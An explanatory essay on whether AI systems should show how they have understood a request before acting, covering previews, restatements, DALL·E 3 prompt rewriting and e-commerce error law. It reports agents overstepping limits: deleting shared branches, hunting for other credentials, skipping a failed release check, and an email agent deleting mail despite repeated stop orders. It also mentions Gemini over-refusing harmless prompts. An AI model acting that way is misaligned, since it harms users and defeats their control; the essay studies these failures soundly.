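# Showing people how an AI system has understood them before it acts

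## From input to interpretation to action

People instruct AI systems by typing, speaking, pointing or gesturing, and the system has to interpret that input before it can act. Its *interpretation* is what it takes the input to mean, including every detail it filled in itself. A poor interpretation in a chat produces an unhelpful answer, but in a system that edits files, sends messages or changes a calendar, it produces an action the person did not ask for. Researchers in human–computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, disagree about whether and when a system should show people its interpretation before it acts. The question predates today's AI systems, but large language models, the text-generating models behind assistants such as ChatGPT, have made it more pressing because they accept requests in any wording and at any level of detail.

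### Fixed and AI-mediated mappings

The Bold button in a word processor makes the selected text bold. A programmer defined that effect in advance, and it is the same for every user. Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, observe that researchers studying such interfaces mostly took the user's intention for granted. They could do so because the button has the same effect whatever the user's reason for pressing it.

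An *AI-mediated mapping* is a link from input to action that a model works out case by case. One of the paper's examples is the request "rewrite these appliance installation instructions for a five-year-old". Nobody wrote a rule in advance for a request like this, so the model has to work out what would suit a five-year-old, and it may produce a different text if the same person asks again.

Earlier programs also guessed at what people meant. *How Systems Treat Intent* (Ram, Kumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes dialogue systems that recognised a speaker's plan from a single utterance, and programs that generalised a procedure from a user's demonstration. Those programs could recognise only a bounded set of things, such as the plans in a library, so a better match against that set would fill in a missing detail. A language model often has no such set, so some uncertainty about what the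 person wants remains however good the model is.

Hutchins, Hollan and Norman described an older version of the same contrast in *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (1985). In an interface built as a conversation, the user describes what should happen, and an intermediary acts on a world the user does not see. In an interface built as a model world, the user acts on visible objects, for instance by drawing a line from a column of numbers to the axis of a graph, and erases the line if the graph comes out wrong. They also observed that the closer a command language comes to the way people think about a particular task, the less it can do outside that task.

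Language models loosen that trade-off considerably, since one text box accepts requests in the user's own terms for a huge range of tasks. But the model translates those words into operations internally, and the user may see nothing of the translation until its effects appear. An AI-mediated mapping with this property is an *opaque mapping*.

### One request, sixteen readings

Suppose that on Wednesday 7 October someone types "Cancel my meetings next Friday" to an assistant that can change their calendar. Four things can come apart:

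- What the person wants: a free day on 16 October, with the weekly team meeting back as usual the week after, and an apology to everyone affected.
- What the person expressed: five words.
- What the system took the words to mean: perhaps 9 October, and the whole weekly series.
- What the system did: whatever changes actually reached the calendar.

Errors can enter at each step. The person can leave something out, the system can fill it in wrongly, and the action can fail to match the interpretation, as when the assistant picks the right Friday but passes the wrong date to the calendar software. Someone who later finds the team meeting missing sees only the result and cannot tell which step failed.

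The five words leave at least four details open.

| Detail | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which Friday | 9 October | 16 October |
| Recurring meetings | That day's occurrence | The whole series |
| "Cancel" | Call the meeting off for everyone | Decline it for this person only |
| Other participants | Send them a notice | Send nothing |

Two options for each of four details give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 readings if each answer applies to the whole day. If each Friday has five meetings and the last three details can vary by meeting, there are 2 × 8⁵ = 65,536 readings. Most are absurd, but some that treat meetings differently are ordinary. For example, a person who runs two of the five meetings and only attends the other three may well want to cancel those two and decline the rest.

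The four details are open in two ways. "Next Friday" and "cancel" have more than one meaning, while the request doesn't mention recurring series or notices at all. This fits a distinction that Ram and colleagues borrow from the theory of meaning, between what an utterance says and what a hearer must infer beyond it. Details that must be inferred are probably easier for both the person and the system to overlook, since nothing in the sentence points to them.

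### Three gulfs

Designers have names for some of these difficulties. The *gulf of execution*, which Donald Norman described with Hutchins and Hollan, is the distance between what a person wants and the actions a system offers for getting it. The *gulf of evaluation* is the effort a person needs to interpret the state of the system and judge whether it meets the goal. In their example of the second, an operator wants to control how fast the water in a tank rises, but the gauge shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it and work out the rate. A gauge that showed the rate would narrow the gulf.

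Subramonyam and colleagues add a *gulf of envisioning*, the distance between a person's initial intentions and a prompt that accounts for what the model can do with them. People facing this gulf may not know exactly what the task should be, how to instruct the model, or what output to expect.

On their account, language models narrow the gulf of execution, because stating an intention is now most of what users have to do, but the gulf of evaluation may grow. The calendar request, for example, takes a few seconds to type. It is much harder to realise beforehand that the assistant will need an answer about recurring meetings, and checking afterwards what happened to the series means paging through several weeks of the calendar. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the gulf of envisioning partly to people's tendency to underspecify prompts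 and partly to the black-box way in which models turn inputs into outputs. On that view, better models alone would not close this gulf, and people also need easier ways to guide them.

### Three kinds of gap

The gulf of envisioning is a person's difficulty in forming a request. Ram and colleagues study what the system does with that request, particularly the assumptions built into its design about details the person left out. Their taxonomy, which they applied to 198 published systems, distinguishes three kinds of gap.

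A gap is *underconstrained* when any reasonable choice would satisfy the person. Someone whose Friday meetings are all informal chats may not care whether the calendar sends notices. The system can pick a default, and the person can change it in the unlikely event that it matters.

A gap is *underexpressed* when the person has a specific answer in mind and has not conveyed it. The typist means 16 October and thinks "next Friday" makes that plain. The system has to recover the intended answer, not just choose a plausible one. It might propose a reading for the person to confirm or correct. An explicit check like this is useful because, as Ram and colleagues point out, a wrong inference looks exactly like a correct one unless someone asks the user.

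The remaining kind, *indeterminate*, covers a person who has not decided but is not indifferent. For example, the organiser of a weekly status meeting that stopped being useful months ago may never have considered ending it, but would have a view if the option came up. The question "did you mean the whole series?" has no true answer at that moment, because the organiser meant nothing either way. Seeing the alternatives helps the organiser form an answer, but also influences it. Ram and colleagues point out that a different set of options could have led to a different intent.

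The philosopher Michael Bratman held that people can commit to a goal without settling every detail of how to reach it, and fill in the plan as they go. An incomplete request is therefore not necessarily careless.

A designer cannot tell from the words of a request which kind of gap it contains. One person does not care about the notices, another is certain that a client must hear about the change, and a third has not thought about it, but all three type the same five words. Every design therefore builds in a guess about its users. An assistant that silently applies a default treats the gap as underconstrained. If the person had an answer in mind, the assistant has replaced it without telling them. An assistant that asks about each detail assumes the opposite, so people who don't care about notices still have to answer a question about them.

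### Previews and approval prompts

A *preview* is anything that shows a person what the system is about to do, so that they can check whether it is what they meant. An *approval prompt* is a request for permission to take one action, and it need not show how the system understood the original request.

In the calendar case, an approval prompt might read "Allow changes to 5 calendar events?" The person wants five events changed, so they would click yes whichever Friday the system has picked. A preview might read "Friday 9 October: cancel 5 meetings and their future occurrences, notify 14 people". Someone who meant to cancel only the meetings on the 16th could then see and correct both the wrong date and the cancellation of future occurrences.

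Approval prompts are common in current products. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software) and found that four relied at least some of the time on frequent requests for a decision from the user. The scientific computing platform described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) is a typical example. It can make an agent present a proposed action and wait for a yes or no before writing a file, running a command or submitting a job. By default, agents edit files in the user's own project folders without asking, but need confirmation to write elsewhere or to submit any job.

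That rule sorts actions by the damage they could do, which is sensible for security but doesn't catch misunderstandings. An edit based on a complete misreading of the request goes through without a prompt, as long as the file is in an allowed folder.

Software practitioners seem to want what an agent is allowed to do kept separate from what the user intended. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 practitioners and a survey of another 115 about the permission requests they get from AI agents. Their answers to these requests depended on factors including whether the action fitted the task, its risk and its scope. The paper concludes that permission systems should distinguish permission from intent. A bare approval prompt describes only what the agent would be allowed to do, so the user has to work out whether that fits what they intended.

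One message can be both a preview and a request for permission, as when a prompt lists the date, the meetings and the notices, and then waits for a yes. A preview can also appear without a request for permission, for instance in a panel that stays open for a few seconds before the system proceeds. With a *clarifying question*, the system asks the person to settle a detail instead of assuming it. The answer to "Do you mean the 9th or the 16th?" cuts the sixteen possible readings to eight and leaves the other three details unsettled.

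### Feedforward and feedback

Design researchers use the word *feedforward* for information that tells the user, before an action, what its result will be. In *Crossing the Bridge over Norman's Gulf of Execution* (2013), Vermeulen, Luyten and colleagues trace this use of the word to a 2002 paper by Djajadiningrat and colleagues. *Feedback* comes during or after the action and tells the user what is happening or has happened. Feedforward helps people cross the gulf of execution, and feedback helps them cross the gulf of evaluation. The simplest example of feedforward is the label on a button. The button's shape is not feedforward, because it shows that the button can be pressed but not what pressing it will do.

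A designer can write a fixed button's label once, but no label written in advance can describe what "Cancel my meetings next Friday" will do. The effect depends on how the model interprets the request, so the system has to generate new feedforward each time. Min and Xia (2025), in *Feedforward in Generative AI*, sketched several ways to do that. In one, a chat interface displays an outline of the coming answer and a small map of its length whenever the user pauses while typing. In another, a user on a shopping site asks to see only linen-textured couches. The AI system could add a filter, run a new search or build a new list, and the design displays the planned operations so that the user can revise them.

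Min and Xia draw the line between feedforward and feedback at the moment the user submits the prompt, so they group clarifying questions with feedback. Their own designs do not quite follow this distinction. One is a cursor that marks where a web agent will click next, which appears long after the user has submitted the request. A button takes effect almost as soon as it is pressed, so it hardly matters where the line is drawn. An AI system takes time between request and effect, and a preview can be useful at any point in that interval. For example, if the system has the wrong date for an event, the person can correct it in a few words before the calendar changes.

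Designers disagree about what the calendar assistant should do in that interval. Some think it should always show its interpretation first, so the person can correct it before anything happens. Others think it should carry out clear requests immediately and show a preview or ask a question only when it is unsure. A third group thinks it should cancel the meetings at once, with the person relying on an undo command or automated checks to deal with mistakes.

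## The case for showing the interpretation first

Four arguments support showing people the system's interpretation before it acts. First, a misreading is easiest to fix before it has effects. Second, people recognise a wrong reading more easily than they can specify a right one. Third, seeing how the system reads their requests teaches people how to ask. Fourth, people need to see an interpretation to authorise it. These arguments are weak in different situations, so one can fail where others still hold.

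### Fixing a misreading early

If the calendar assistant picks the wrong Friday, a preview lets the person correct it in a few words. Once the assistant has cancelled that day's five meetings, the person can restore them in the calendar software but still has to write to the 14 people who received a cancellation, some of whom have already made other plans for that time.

Misreadings also do more harm the longer they go unnoticed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines three AI agents that search for sources and write up an answer. It reports that an agent given an incomplete question may return a well-cited answer to a broader or different question, usually without indicating that information was missing. Someone could read the whole answer, and act on it, before realising that it doesn't apply to their situation.

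A preview has a cost too, and the person pays it on every request, including the ones the system read correctly. Roughly, a preview is worth its cost when

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance of a misreading, d is the chance that the person notices it in the preview, L is the extra cost of fixing it afterwards, and c is the cost of reading the preview. To take some invented numbers, suppose the system misreads one request in 50, the person notices half of the misreadings, and a late fix takes 30 minutes longer than an early one. The preview then saves 18 seconds per request on average, so it is worth having if it takes five seconds to read. If an undo command fixes everything in 20 seconds, the average saving falls to 0.2 seconds, and almost any preview costs more than it saves.

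The argument that misunderstandings are harder to fix after the system acts is therefore weakest for actions that people can reverse quickly and completely. It is also weak when the result is easier to judge than a description of it. For example, most people would rather glance at a generated picture than read a description of it first.

### Recognising a wrong reading

Rejecting a bad interpretation of the calendar request is easier than specifying the request fully, which would require the person to foresee and answer four questions. To reject the interpretation, they only have to see "and their future occurrences" on the screen and realise that they didn't mean that. Menus rely on the same difference, since people can recognise a command they could not have named.

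Min and Xia describe a document editor with a slider that runs from "informal" to "formal". Few writers could say where on that scale they want a letter to be, but if the editor shows example phrases as the slider moves, they can stop at one that sounds right. The outline in their chat interface could work similarly. Someone who asks what a prototyping method is might see the outline and realise that they also want to know the method's advantages and limitations. Min and Xia offer these as design proposals and did not test them on users.

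The main difficulty is that a preview can include only the requirements the system has identified. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested 16 models on 205 simulated scenarios in which the request looks simple but the right solution depends on something the user left unsaid, such as a privacy boundary or an accessibility need. The agent could discover the missing requirement by exploring its surroundings. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios. Newer models may well do better, but a requirement the model misses will not appear in its list of planned steps. A person could still notice the omission, but that takes the same foresight as writing a complete request.

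A longer preview would leave out less but be harder to read. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2023) warn in *Next Steps for Human-Centered Generative AI* that too much control overwhelms people, while too little leaves them unable to steer.

Whether someone can recognize a mistake in a preview also depends on the person. A programmer may spot the mistake in a deletion command that means nothing to someone who has never typed one. A person who has not yet decided what they want has nothing to compare the preview with.

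### Learning how to ask

Part of the gulf of envisioning is that people who know what they want must still choose, from a nearly endless range of wordings, one that the system will reliably turn into a satisfactory result. *What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) calls this problem *abstraction matching*.

Users learn little about what a system can do from stock examples. Microsoft's Cortana assistant offered the sample question "What's on my calendar tomorrow?", but Liu and colleagues point out that users couldn't tell from this whether it would also answer a question about their boss's calendar. A restatement of the user's own request is more informative because it starts from something they wanted and corresponds to what the system did with it. In an experiment with 24 spreadsheet users, people who saw their requests restated this way came to understand the model's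 abilities, and the wording it needed, better than those given general advice on writing queries.

That result supports a narrower claim than "previews teach". The restatements were commands that people could edit and send again, and Liu and colleagues distinguish them from a display that only tells people how the system understood the query. The restatement also doesn't have to come before the action to teach people. In their system the code ran and the user saw the output, and a restatement next to a finished result could teach just as much. Learning is therefore a reason to show the interpretation at some point, but it does little to settle when.

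What people learn about wording their requests may not last, either. Liu and colleagues suggest that people could confuse the subtly different "dialects" of two systems. A new version of the same model might also respond differently to a familiar phrase. As models accept more wordings, people have less to learn about wording, but they would still benefit from learning which details to mention, such as whether a request about meetings includes recurring ones.

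### Authorising an action

The last argument is that the user may not have given permission for what the agent does. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) points out that when an agent picks one reading of an underspecified request and acts on it, it is assuming what the user wants. The user agreed to the wording of the request but may never have considered the resulting action.

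Anthropic applies a strict version of this principle in its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a setting in which a second model approves or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic instructs that model to treat the user's message as the limit of what the user has authorised, so anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

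The principle that nobody can authorise what they cannot see would, if taken literally, rule out most delegation. Someone who asks a travel agent for a quiet hotel near a conference has authorised any reasonable hotel that fits, and does not need to approve the room number. A more defensible principle is that a request authorises the choices a competent helper would be expected to make, and the person needs to see any others. But somebody then has to decide which choices the person needs to see. If the system decides, this position comes close to the rival view that systems should show their interpretation or ask only when unsure.

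A person can also see an interpretation without authorising it. The law firm Proskauer, in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, suggests that people who grow used to a shopping agent may approve its purchases without vetting them. Their click would make it look as if they had accepted an interpretation they never read, which could leave them worse off in a dispute than if they had been shown no preview.

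### Why capable models make misreadings harder to notice

Ten years ago, a voice assistant could set a two-minute timer, but only a few phrasings worked reliably. When people used another, the assistant often gave an error message or did nothing. This was annoying, but people could tell that the request had failed, and they only had to rephrase it.

Language models rarely fail in this way. They can interpret a far wider range of wordings, which makes it harder for people to learn which ones control the model well. Liu and colleagues call this problem *fuzzy abstraction matching*, a term from an earlier paper by Sarkar and others. A language model may interpret a sentence that an earlier system could not, but in a way that the person can neither see nor generalise from.

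Suppose an older assistant rejected 30 of 100 requests with an error message and silently misread two, while a newer one rejects none and silently misreads five. Total failures fall from 32 to five, but silent misreadings rise from two to five. These numbers are invented, and a good enough model would reduce both kinds of failure. Nearly all the remaining failures would still be silent.

A capable model's output also tends to look good even when the model has silently misread the request. When the research agents in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* answered the wrong question, they supported their answers with citations, which people usually take as a sign of care.

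Models' silence about ambiguous requests is harder to excuse because they can often tell that a request is ambiguous. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) cites a finding by Su and Cardie that models often flag an ambiguity when asked about it, yet answer the ambiguous request directly. It also cites work by Deng and colleagues in which search agents given ambiguous queries rarely asked the user anything. In such cases the model could have produced the information the person needed, but the system's design gave it no occasion to.

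### How trust outruns checking

Someone new to an assistant may sensibly check everything it does and find that most of the results are right. But they cannot see which results followed from their request and which depended on a lucky guess. If the request involves recurring meetings, for example, the result looks the same whether the assistant followed an instruction about them or guessed correctly. So the person credits the assistant with understanding when some of its success came from assumptions that happened to be right.

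Each check that finds nothing makes the next one feel less worthwhile. Suppose the assistant misreads one request in 50. About 55% of people who carefully check their first 30 results will find no mistakes (0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55). If they then stop checking, they will discover later misreadings, on average two per 100 requests, only through the consequences.

The assistant may also misunderstand people more often than they realize. When someone checks a result and overlooks a misreading, they count it as a success, so the error increases their trust in the assistant.

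People tend to give a trusted assistant bigger jobs, where its past record is a poor guide. In *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), Shyamal Anadkat, who used to work at OpenAI, says that a system with 95% accuracy on individual steps becomes chaotic over a 20-step workflow. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Someone whose trust comes from watching single steps will expect a much higher success rate.

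A preview could interrupt this process by labeling the assistant's guesses. A person who sees "assuming you mean only this Friday's occurrence" twenty times learns that the assistant makes an assumption there, even if it is right every time. But people can stop reading previews for the same reason they stop checking results, and Anthropic's report that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts suggests they might.

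This account is mostly reasoning about what people can infer from experience. The incidents below show that each step happens, but they can't show how often.

### Deleted branches and a cancelled job

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved, and its account of auto mode includes several examples adapted from that log. In one, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a piece of software, and it can exist on the programmer's own computer, on a shared server or on both. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

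The agent had assumed that "branches" included those on the server and that "old" meant whatever its pattern matched. A preview that listed the branches by name under the heading "Delete from the shared server" would have revealed both assumptions. A prompt asking for permission to run a git command would have revealed them only to a user who read and understood the command.

Another user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared group of computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the closest name, and tried to delete it. As Anthropic notes, the job could have belonged to someone else. The preview would have needed to show the job's full name and owner, because the user could not have told from a job number alone whether the agent had picked the right job.

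Anthropic attributes the deleted branches to a "misinterpreted instruction" in one place and to overeagerness in another, meaning that an agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. Outsiders can't tell which is right, but a preview would have shown the deletion on the shared server in either case.

Two other cases from the log are less favourable to previews. One agent met a login error mid-task and started searching configuration files for other credentials. Another ran a command to release software and, when a preliminary check failed, reran it with an option that skipped the check. Neither agent had misread the request, and a preview at the start could not have mentioned these actions because the agents chose them only after something went wrong. To cover such cases, a system would have to show its plan again whenever the plan changed.

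These are the developer's own short summaries, from an article about a product designed to block such actions. They show that the misreadings happened, but not how common they were or how much damage they did.

### Rewritten image prompts

OpenAI deliberately built a hidden interpretation step into its image generator, DALL·E 3. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT rewrites the user's prompt before the image model receives it. The rewriting adds detail, which OpenAI found improves the images. It also removes the names of public figures and gives the people in the image more varied descriptions when the user hasn't described them.

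Developers who used DALL·E 3 in their own software could not turn off its prompt rewriting. OpenAI's *What's new with DALL·E-3?*, a guide for those developers, gives the example "An infinite, uniform grid of tessellated cubes." The rewritten version has 54 words instead of seven and specifies an isometric perspective, light that reflects consistently from every surface, and the look of a digital rendering. Someone who wanted a flat line drawing would not have known why they kept getting something else.

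In *For Dalle-3 API users. Automatic prompt modification is a deep rabbit hole!*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer reported typing "images of ducks" and finding that the system had turned it into a description of a serene setting. Another, in *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, added "Do not revise my prompt" and found that it made no difference. OpenAI's documentation, which a user quotes in *Dalle-3 is unusable via API*, told developers that they could read the revised prompt in the returned data. But by then the system had already made the picture, and people using an app built on DALL·E 3 would see the revision only if the app's developer chose to display it.

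OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that automatic rewriting may alter what a prompt means, and that early versions sometimes added people to scenes or gave human characteristics to nonhuman things. A preview of the rewritten prompt would have let a user remove an added person before the system drew the image.

A preview would save little time or money here, since an unwanted image of a duck pond wastes only a few seconds and a small fee. The stronger argument is that users would learn from it. A user who never sees the rewritten prompt may spend many attempts adjusting their own words without discovering that the system is changing them. OpenAI did have a reason not to let people edit the rewritten prompt freely, because some of the changes enforced its content rules. But it could have shown them the revision before generating the image, without making every part of it editable.

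Google's Gemini is often mentioned alongside DALL·E 3, but there is less evidence about how it worked. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. The pictures that drew attention on social media included a Black woman as a founding father of the United States, and Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers. The Associated Press reported in *Google says its AI image-generator would sometimes 'overcompensate' for diversity* that it could not independently verify which prompts had produced them.

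Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless prompts. It was applying an assumption about what users wanted, and users learned of it from the images. Raghavan does not mention prompt rewriting, so his account confirms the hidden assumption but does not establish whether Gemini also rewrote users' prompts.

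The difference affects what a preview could have shown. If a system rewrites the prompt, it can display the revised text. If training has built the assumption into the model, there may be no such text. The system would then have to describe what it was about to draw, and that description could leave the assumption out.

### The email agent that was told to wait

Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had been using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to manage a test inbox, and it had worked well for weeks. In February 2026 she pointed it at her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting her emails.

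Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduced Yue's posts and a screenshot of the exchange. At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it three times to stop, but it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

She said the real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software condenses a conversation that is too long for the model to process at once. Her original instruction was lost as a result.

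Accounts differ on how many emails the agent deleted. Goldman writes that it deleted the entire inbox. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents with an AI-generated summary, reports that it deleted hundreds of emails. One command in the screenshot targets everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of emails to keep, which fits the lower figure better.

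The agent apparently interpreted Yue's request correctly at first, and it had followed similar instructions in the test inbox, so this incident probably wasn't the plain misreading that people sometimes call it. If the agent had restated the request at the start, it would have said that it would only make suggestions, and Yue would have been reassured for no good reason. It would have helped to show her a list of the emails just before the first deletion and wait for her answer.

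That is roughly what she had asked for, but her request was a sentence in the text that the software condensed. If the mail program itself had refused to delete anything until she confirmed, the safeguard would not have depended on what the model retained.

The incident closely fits the account of growing trust. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* describes the agent as having gained Yue's trust on small tasks. She called the incident a "rookie mistake". The agent had worked successfully for weeks, but on an inbox too small to trigger the failure, so that success was no evidence of how it would handle the large one.

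### The law on correcting errors

Legislators faced a simpler version of this problem when shopping moved online. A customer who orders the wrong quantity from a person can often correct the mistake in the same conversation, but with an automated system the goods may ship before the customer notices.

Article 11(2) of the European Union's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 requires online providers to give customers "appropriate, effective and accessible technical means" of identifying and correcting input errors before they place an order. Article 10(1)(c) also requires providers to explain those means in advance. Businesses can agree with each other to drop both requirements, but not with consumers. Neither requirement covers contracts made entirely by email or equivalent individual communications.

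The Directive does not define "input errors". The most natural reading is mistakes in what the customer entered, such as a wrong quantity or a mistyped address. If the customer types the right thing and the shop's AI system misreads it, Article 11(2) does not clearly apply. A shop that complies may still protect the customer by accident. Shops usually comply by showing a summary of the order with a button to change it, and if the summary lists what the shop will actually supply, the customer can notice the system's misreading as well as their own mistakes.

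That protection disappears when the customer's own AI agent does the shopping. The agent reads the shop's summary and clicks, and the customer never sees the summary.

Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law. Under section 10(2), a person who makes an error while dealing with another party's "electronic agent" can avoid the error's effect if the agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. An electronic agent is a program that acts without a human reviewing each step. The person must promptly report the error, return or destroy whatever they received as the other party instructs, and must not have benefited from what they received. Parties cannot contract out of this rule.

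The drafters explain in their official comment that they wanted to give businesses an incentive to build in such an opportunity, and they suggest a confirmation screen. A business that leaves out the screen risks losing the sale. However, their screen repeats the information the customer initially approved, which lets the customer catch a typing error but doesn't necessarily show how a model has interpreted the input.

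Section 10(2) does not cover a model's misreading. The comment limits it to errors made by individuals and leaves an electronic agent's mistake, which it calls a "system error," to other rules. The provision also concerns dealings with someone else's program. Proskauer gives the example of a user who tells an AI tool to buy two boxes of "101 Dalmatians Premium" dog food and ends up with 101 two-packs of food for Dalmatians. Section 10(2) would not help this user, who typed the order correctly and was dealing with their own tool.

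Section 10(1) comes closer, since it covers changes and errors in transmission between the parties, whether a human or a machine caused them. In one of the drafters' examples, a buyer's own computer system turns an order for 100 widgets into one for 1,000, which is quite like the dog food case. But the rule helps only if the buyer and seller had agreed on a procedure for detecting such errors, the buyer followed it, the seller did not, and the procedure would have caught the mistake. An ordinary shopper has no such agreement with a shop, so the dispute falls under the general law of mistake and the terms of the contract.

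A shopper whose AI agent misreads a prompt is in a poor legal position. Section 14 of the Act allows two programs to form a contract even if no person was aware of the programs' actions. Proskauer thinks section 10 may still be relevant to misunderstood prompts, but expects courts to look first at the AI tool's terms of service. In their terms, makers of early AI agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and asked users to cover any resulting claims. Under such terms, users pay for a misreading they had no chance to see.

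## Previews and restatements

The oldest way to show users how a system has understood them is to restate their request before acting on it. Edgar Codd, the IBM researcher who devised the relational database, proposed this in 1974 in *Seven Steps to Rendezvous with the Casual User*. *Codd's Dream*, by jpmonteiro, explains that Codd's "casual user" was someone who wanted information from a database but had no training as a computer specialist.

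The user of Codd's program, Rendezvous, typed a question in English. Rendezvous translated it into a formal query, asked the user about anything it could not resolve, and then restated the query in English. It searched the database only after the user agreed that the restatement was what they meant.

A restatement like this is useful because it comes from the formal query, not from the user's words. The biography printed with Codd's Turing Award lecture credits him with an "English analyzing and synthesizing subsystem", and a restatement needs the synthesizing part. If the calendar assistant merely echoed the request ("You want to cancel your meetings next Friday. Is that right?"), users would say yes whichever Friday they had in mind. An assistant built like Rendezvous would first work out what changes it was going to make and then describe them: "I will delete 5 events on Friday 9 October,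 delete every later event in the same series, and email 14 people."

In *A STEP Towards Realizing Codd's Vision of Rendezvous with the Casual User*, Minock (2007) used a grammar to translate English phrases into formal queries and back, but an administrator had to write the grammar for each subject, which took a lot of work. A language model can translate English into a query without such a grammar. However, it follows no fixed rules that could be reversed, so the designer has to find another way to translate the query back into English.

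### Restatements that work as commands

Liu and colleagues found such a route for spreadsheets. In their system, an add-in for Microsoft Excel, a request goes through a loop:

1. The user types a request, such as "calculate average mission length", beside a table of astronauts.
2. Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, writes a short program in the language Python. The system runs it and adds the result to the spreadsheet, in this case as a new column.
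3. A conventional program, with no language model in it, analyses the Python and translates it into numbered steps in English.
4. The user reads the steps and can edit, add or delete them. A button joins the edited steps into a new request and sends it round the loop again.

Liu and colleagues call this *grounded abstraction matching*. The steps are grounded because they correspond to the code the system wrote and concern a task the user really has. Users never see the Python code.

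In the astronaut example, the table lists each person's total hours in space and the names of their missions. The steps are to create a column called "Mission Length", then divide the hours by the number of times "STS" appears in the list of missions. "STS" was the prefix for Space Shuttle flights, so the program counts only those. An astronaut who never flew on the Shuttle gets an empty cell, which the user may notice.

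Joseph Acaba's cell is more dangerous because the wrong answer looks plausible. He spent 3,307 hours in space over two missions, one on the Shuttle and one on a Soyuz, so his average is 1,653.5 hours. The program would count only the Shuttle mission, divide by one and report 3,307. Anyone who reads the phrase "count 'STS'" can see the mistake and change the step so that it counts the commas in the list of missions and adds one.

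Liu and colleagues distinguish their steps from two other things a system could display. It could show how it understood the words of the request, as the question-answering site Wolfram Alpha does, or explain what the generated code does. Their steps tell users how to ask for what the system thinks they just asked for. In the calendar case, the difference might look like this:

| What the display conveys | Example |
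|---|---|
| How the system understood the words | "Next Friday" = 9 October; "cancel" = call off for everyone |
| What the code does | Finds each event that starts on 9 October, looks up its series, removes the series, then calls the mail service |
| How to ask for this action | Delete all events on 9 October 2026 and their future occurrences, and email the participants |

Only the last of these could be entered back into the text box and reliably produce the same action. It also conveys much of the same information as the other two. People in the study used the steps as explanations, even though Liu and colleagues had not designed them for that.

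Serving both purposes requires compromises in the wording. Codex responded well to the word "string", a programmer's term for a piece of text, but most spreadsheet users don't know it. Liu and colleagues used "text" after checking that the model still worked with it. Counting was harder because Python numbers the items in a list from zero, so a request for "the item in position 1" produced the second item. Their system adds one to such numbers before displaying them and subtracts one before sending them back to the model, so the user reads and edits a slightly different command from the one the model receives.

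A restatement that works as a command should also give the same result when the user sends it back unchanged. Liu and colleagues tested this with 126 requests based on questions from a programming forum and 191 from their study, and the result was the same about 85% of the time. In the remaining cases, a user who approved every step and resubmitted them would have got a different result, even if the steps had described the first program accurately.

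The steps appear after the code has run, so they are feedback on the first attempt and a preview only for the next one. This order is harmless in a spreadsheet where the system can add columns but cannot overwrite the original data. It would be a problem in a calendar assistant, which would explain what it had done only after cancelling the meetings.

The assistant would have to hold the action back, as Rendezvous did, but the user would then lose a cue to check the steps. In the astronaut example, the empty cells prompt the user to read the steps closely. Someone who sees the steps before any result must find the mistake just by reading them.

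### Restatements compared with good advice

In Liu and colleagues' experiment with 24 spreadsheet users, half used the system described above. The other half used the same system with guidance based on research on prompting instead of restatements. The guidance encouraged them to break the task into steps, specify what kind of result they expected, and check that the request did not depend on outside knowledge.

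Both groups worked through three tasks while thinking aloud. They had to count New Orleans's Super Bowl wins, calculate the astronauts' average mission length, and mark which houses in a table met three conditions.

The restatements made no clear difference on the usual measures. All 24 people completed every task. The group with restatements took about 33 minutes on average and the other group about 28. That gap could easily be chance, and thinking aloud distorts timings. On the task about houses, people with restatements averaged 4.5 attempts before reaching a solution, against 2.4 for the other group, but the numbers of attempts did not differ significantly either. The two groups also gave similar ratings of workload and usability.

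The difference was in how people recovered from failed attempts. In the Super Bowl task, the model sometimes counted the games played in New Orleans instead of the games the New Orleans team had won. The answer was a single plausible number, so people could not spot the misreading from the result alone. They could spot it in the restatement, where the first step was to select the rows with New Orleans in the "Host City" column. One participant reported seeing this immediately and redirecting the system to the "Winner" column.

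People given restatements were also better at recognising a partly right result. They built on such a result by moving to the next step of the task 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group. In the two longer tasks, they threw away their request and started over 3 times, compared with 10. The overall pattern of rewriting differed significantly between the groups, but the test counted individual rewrites and each person contributed several, which probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

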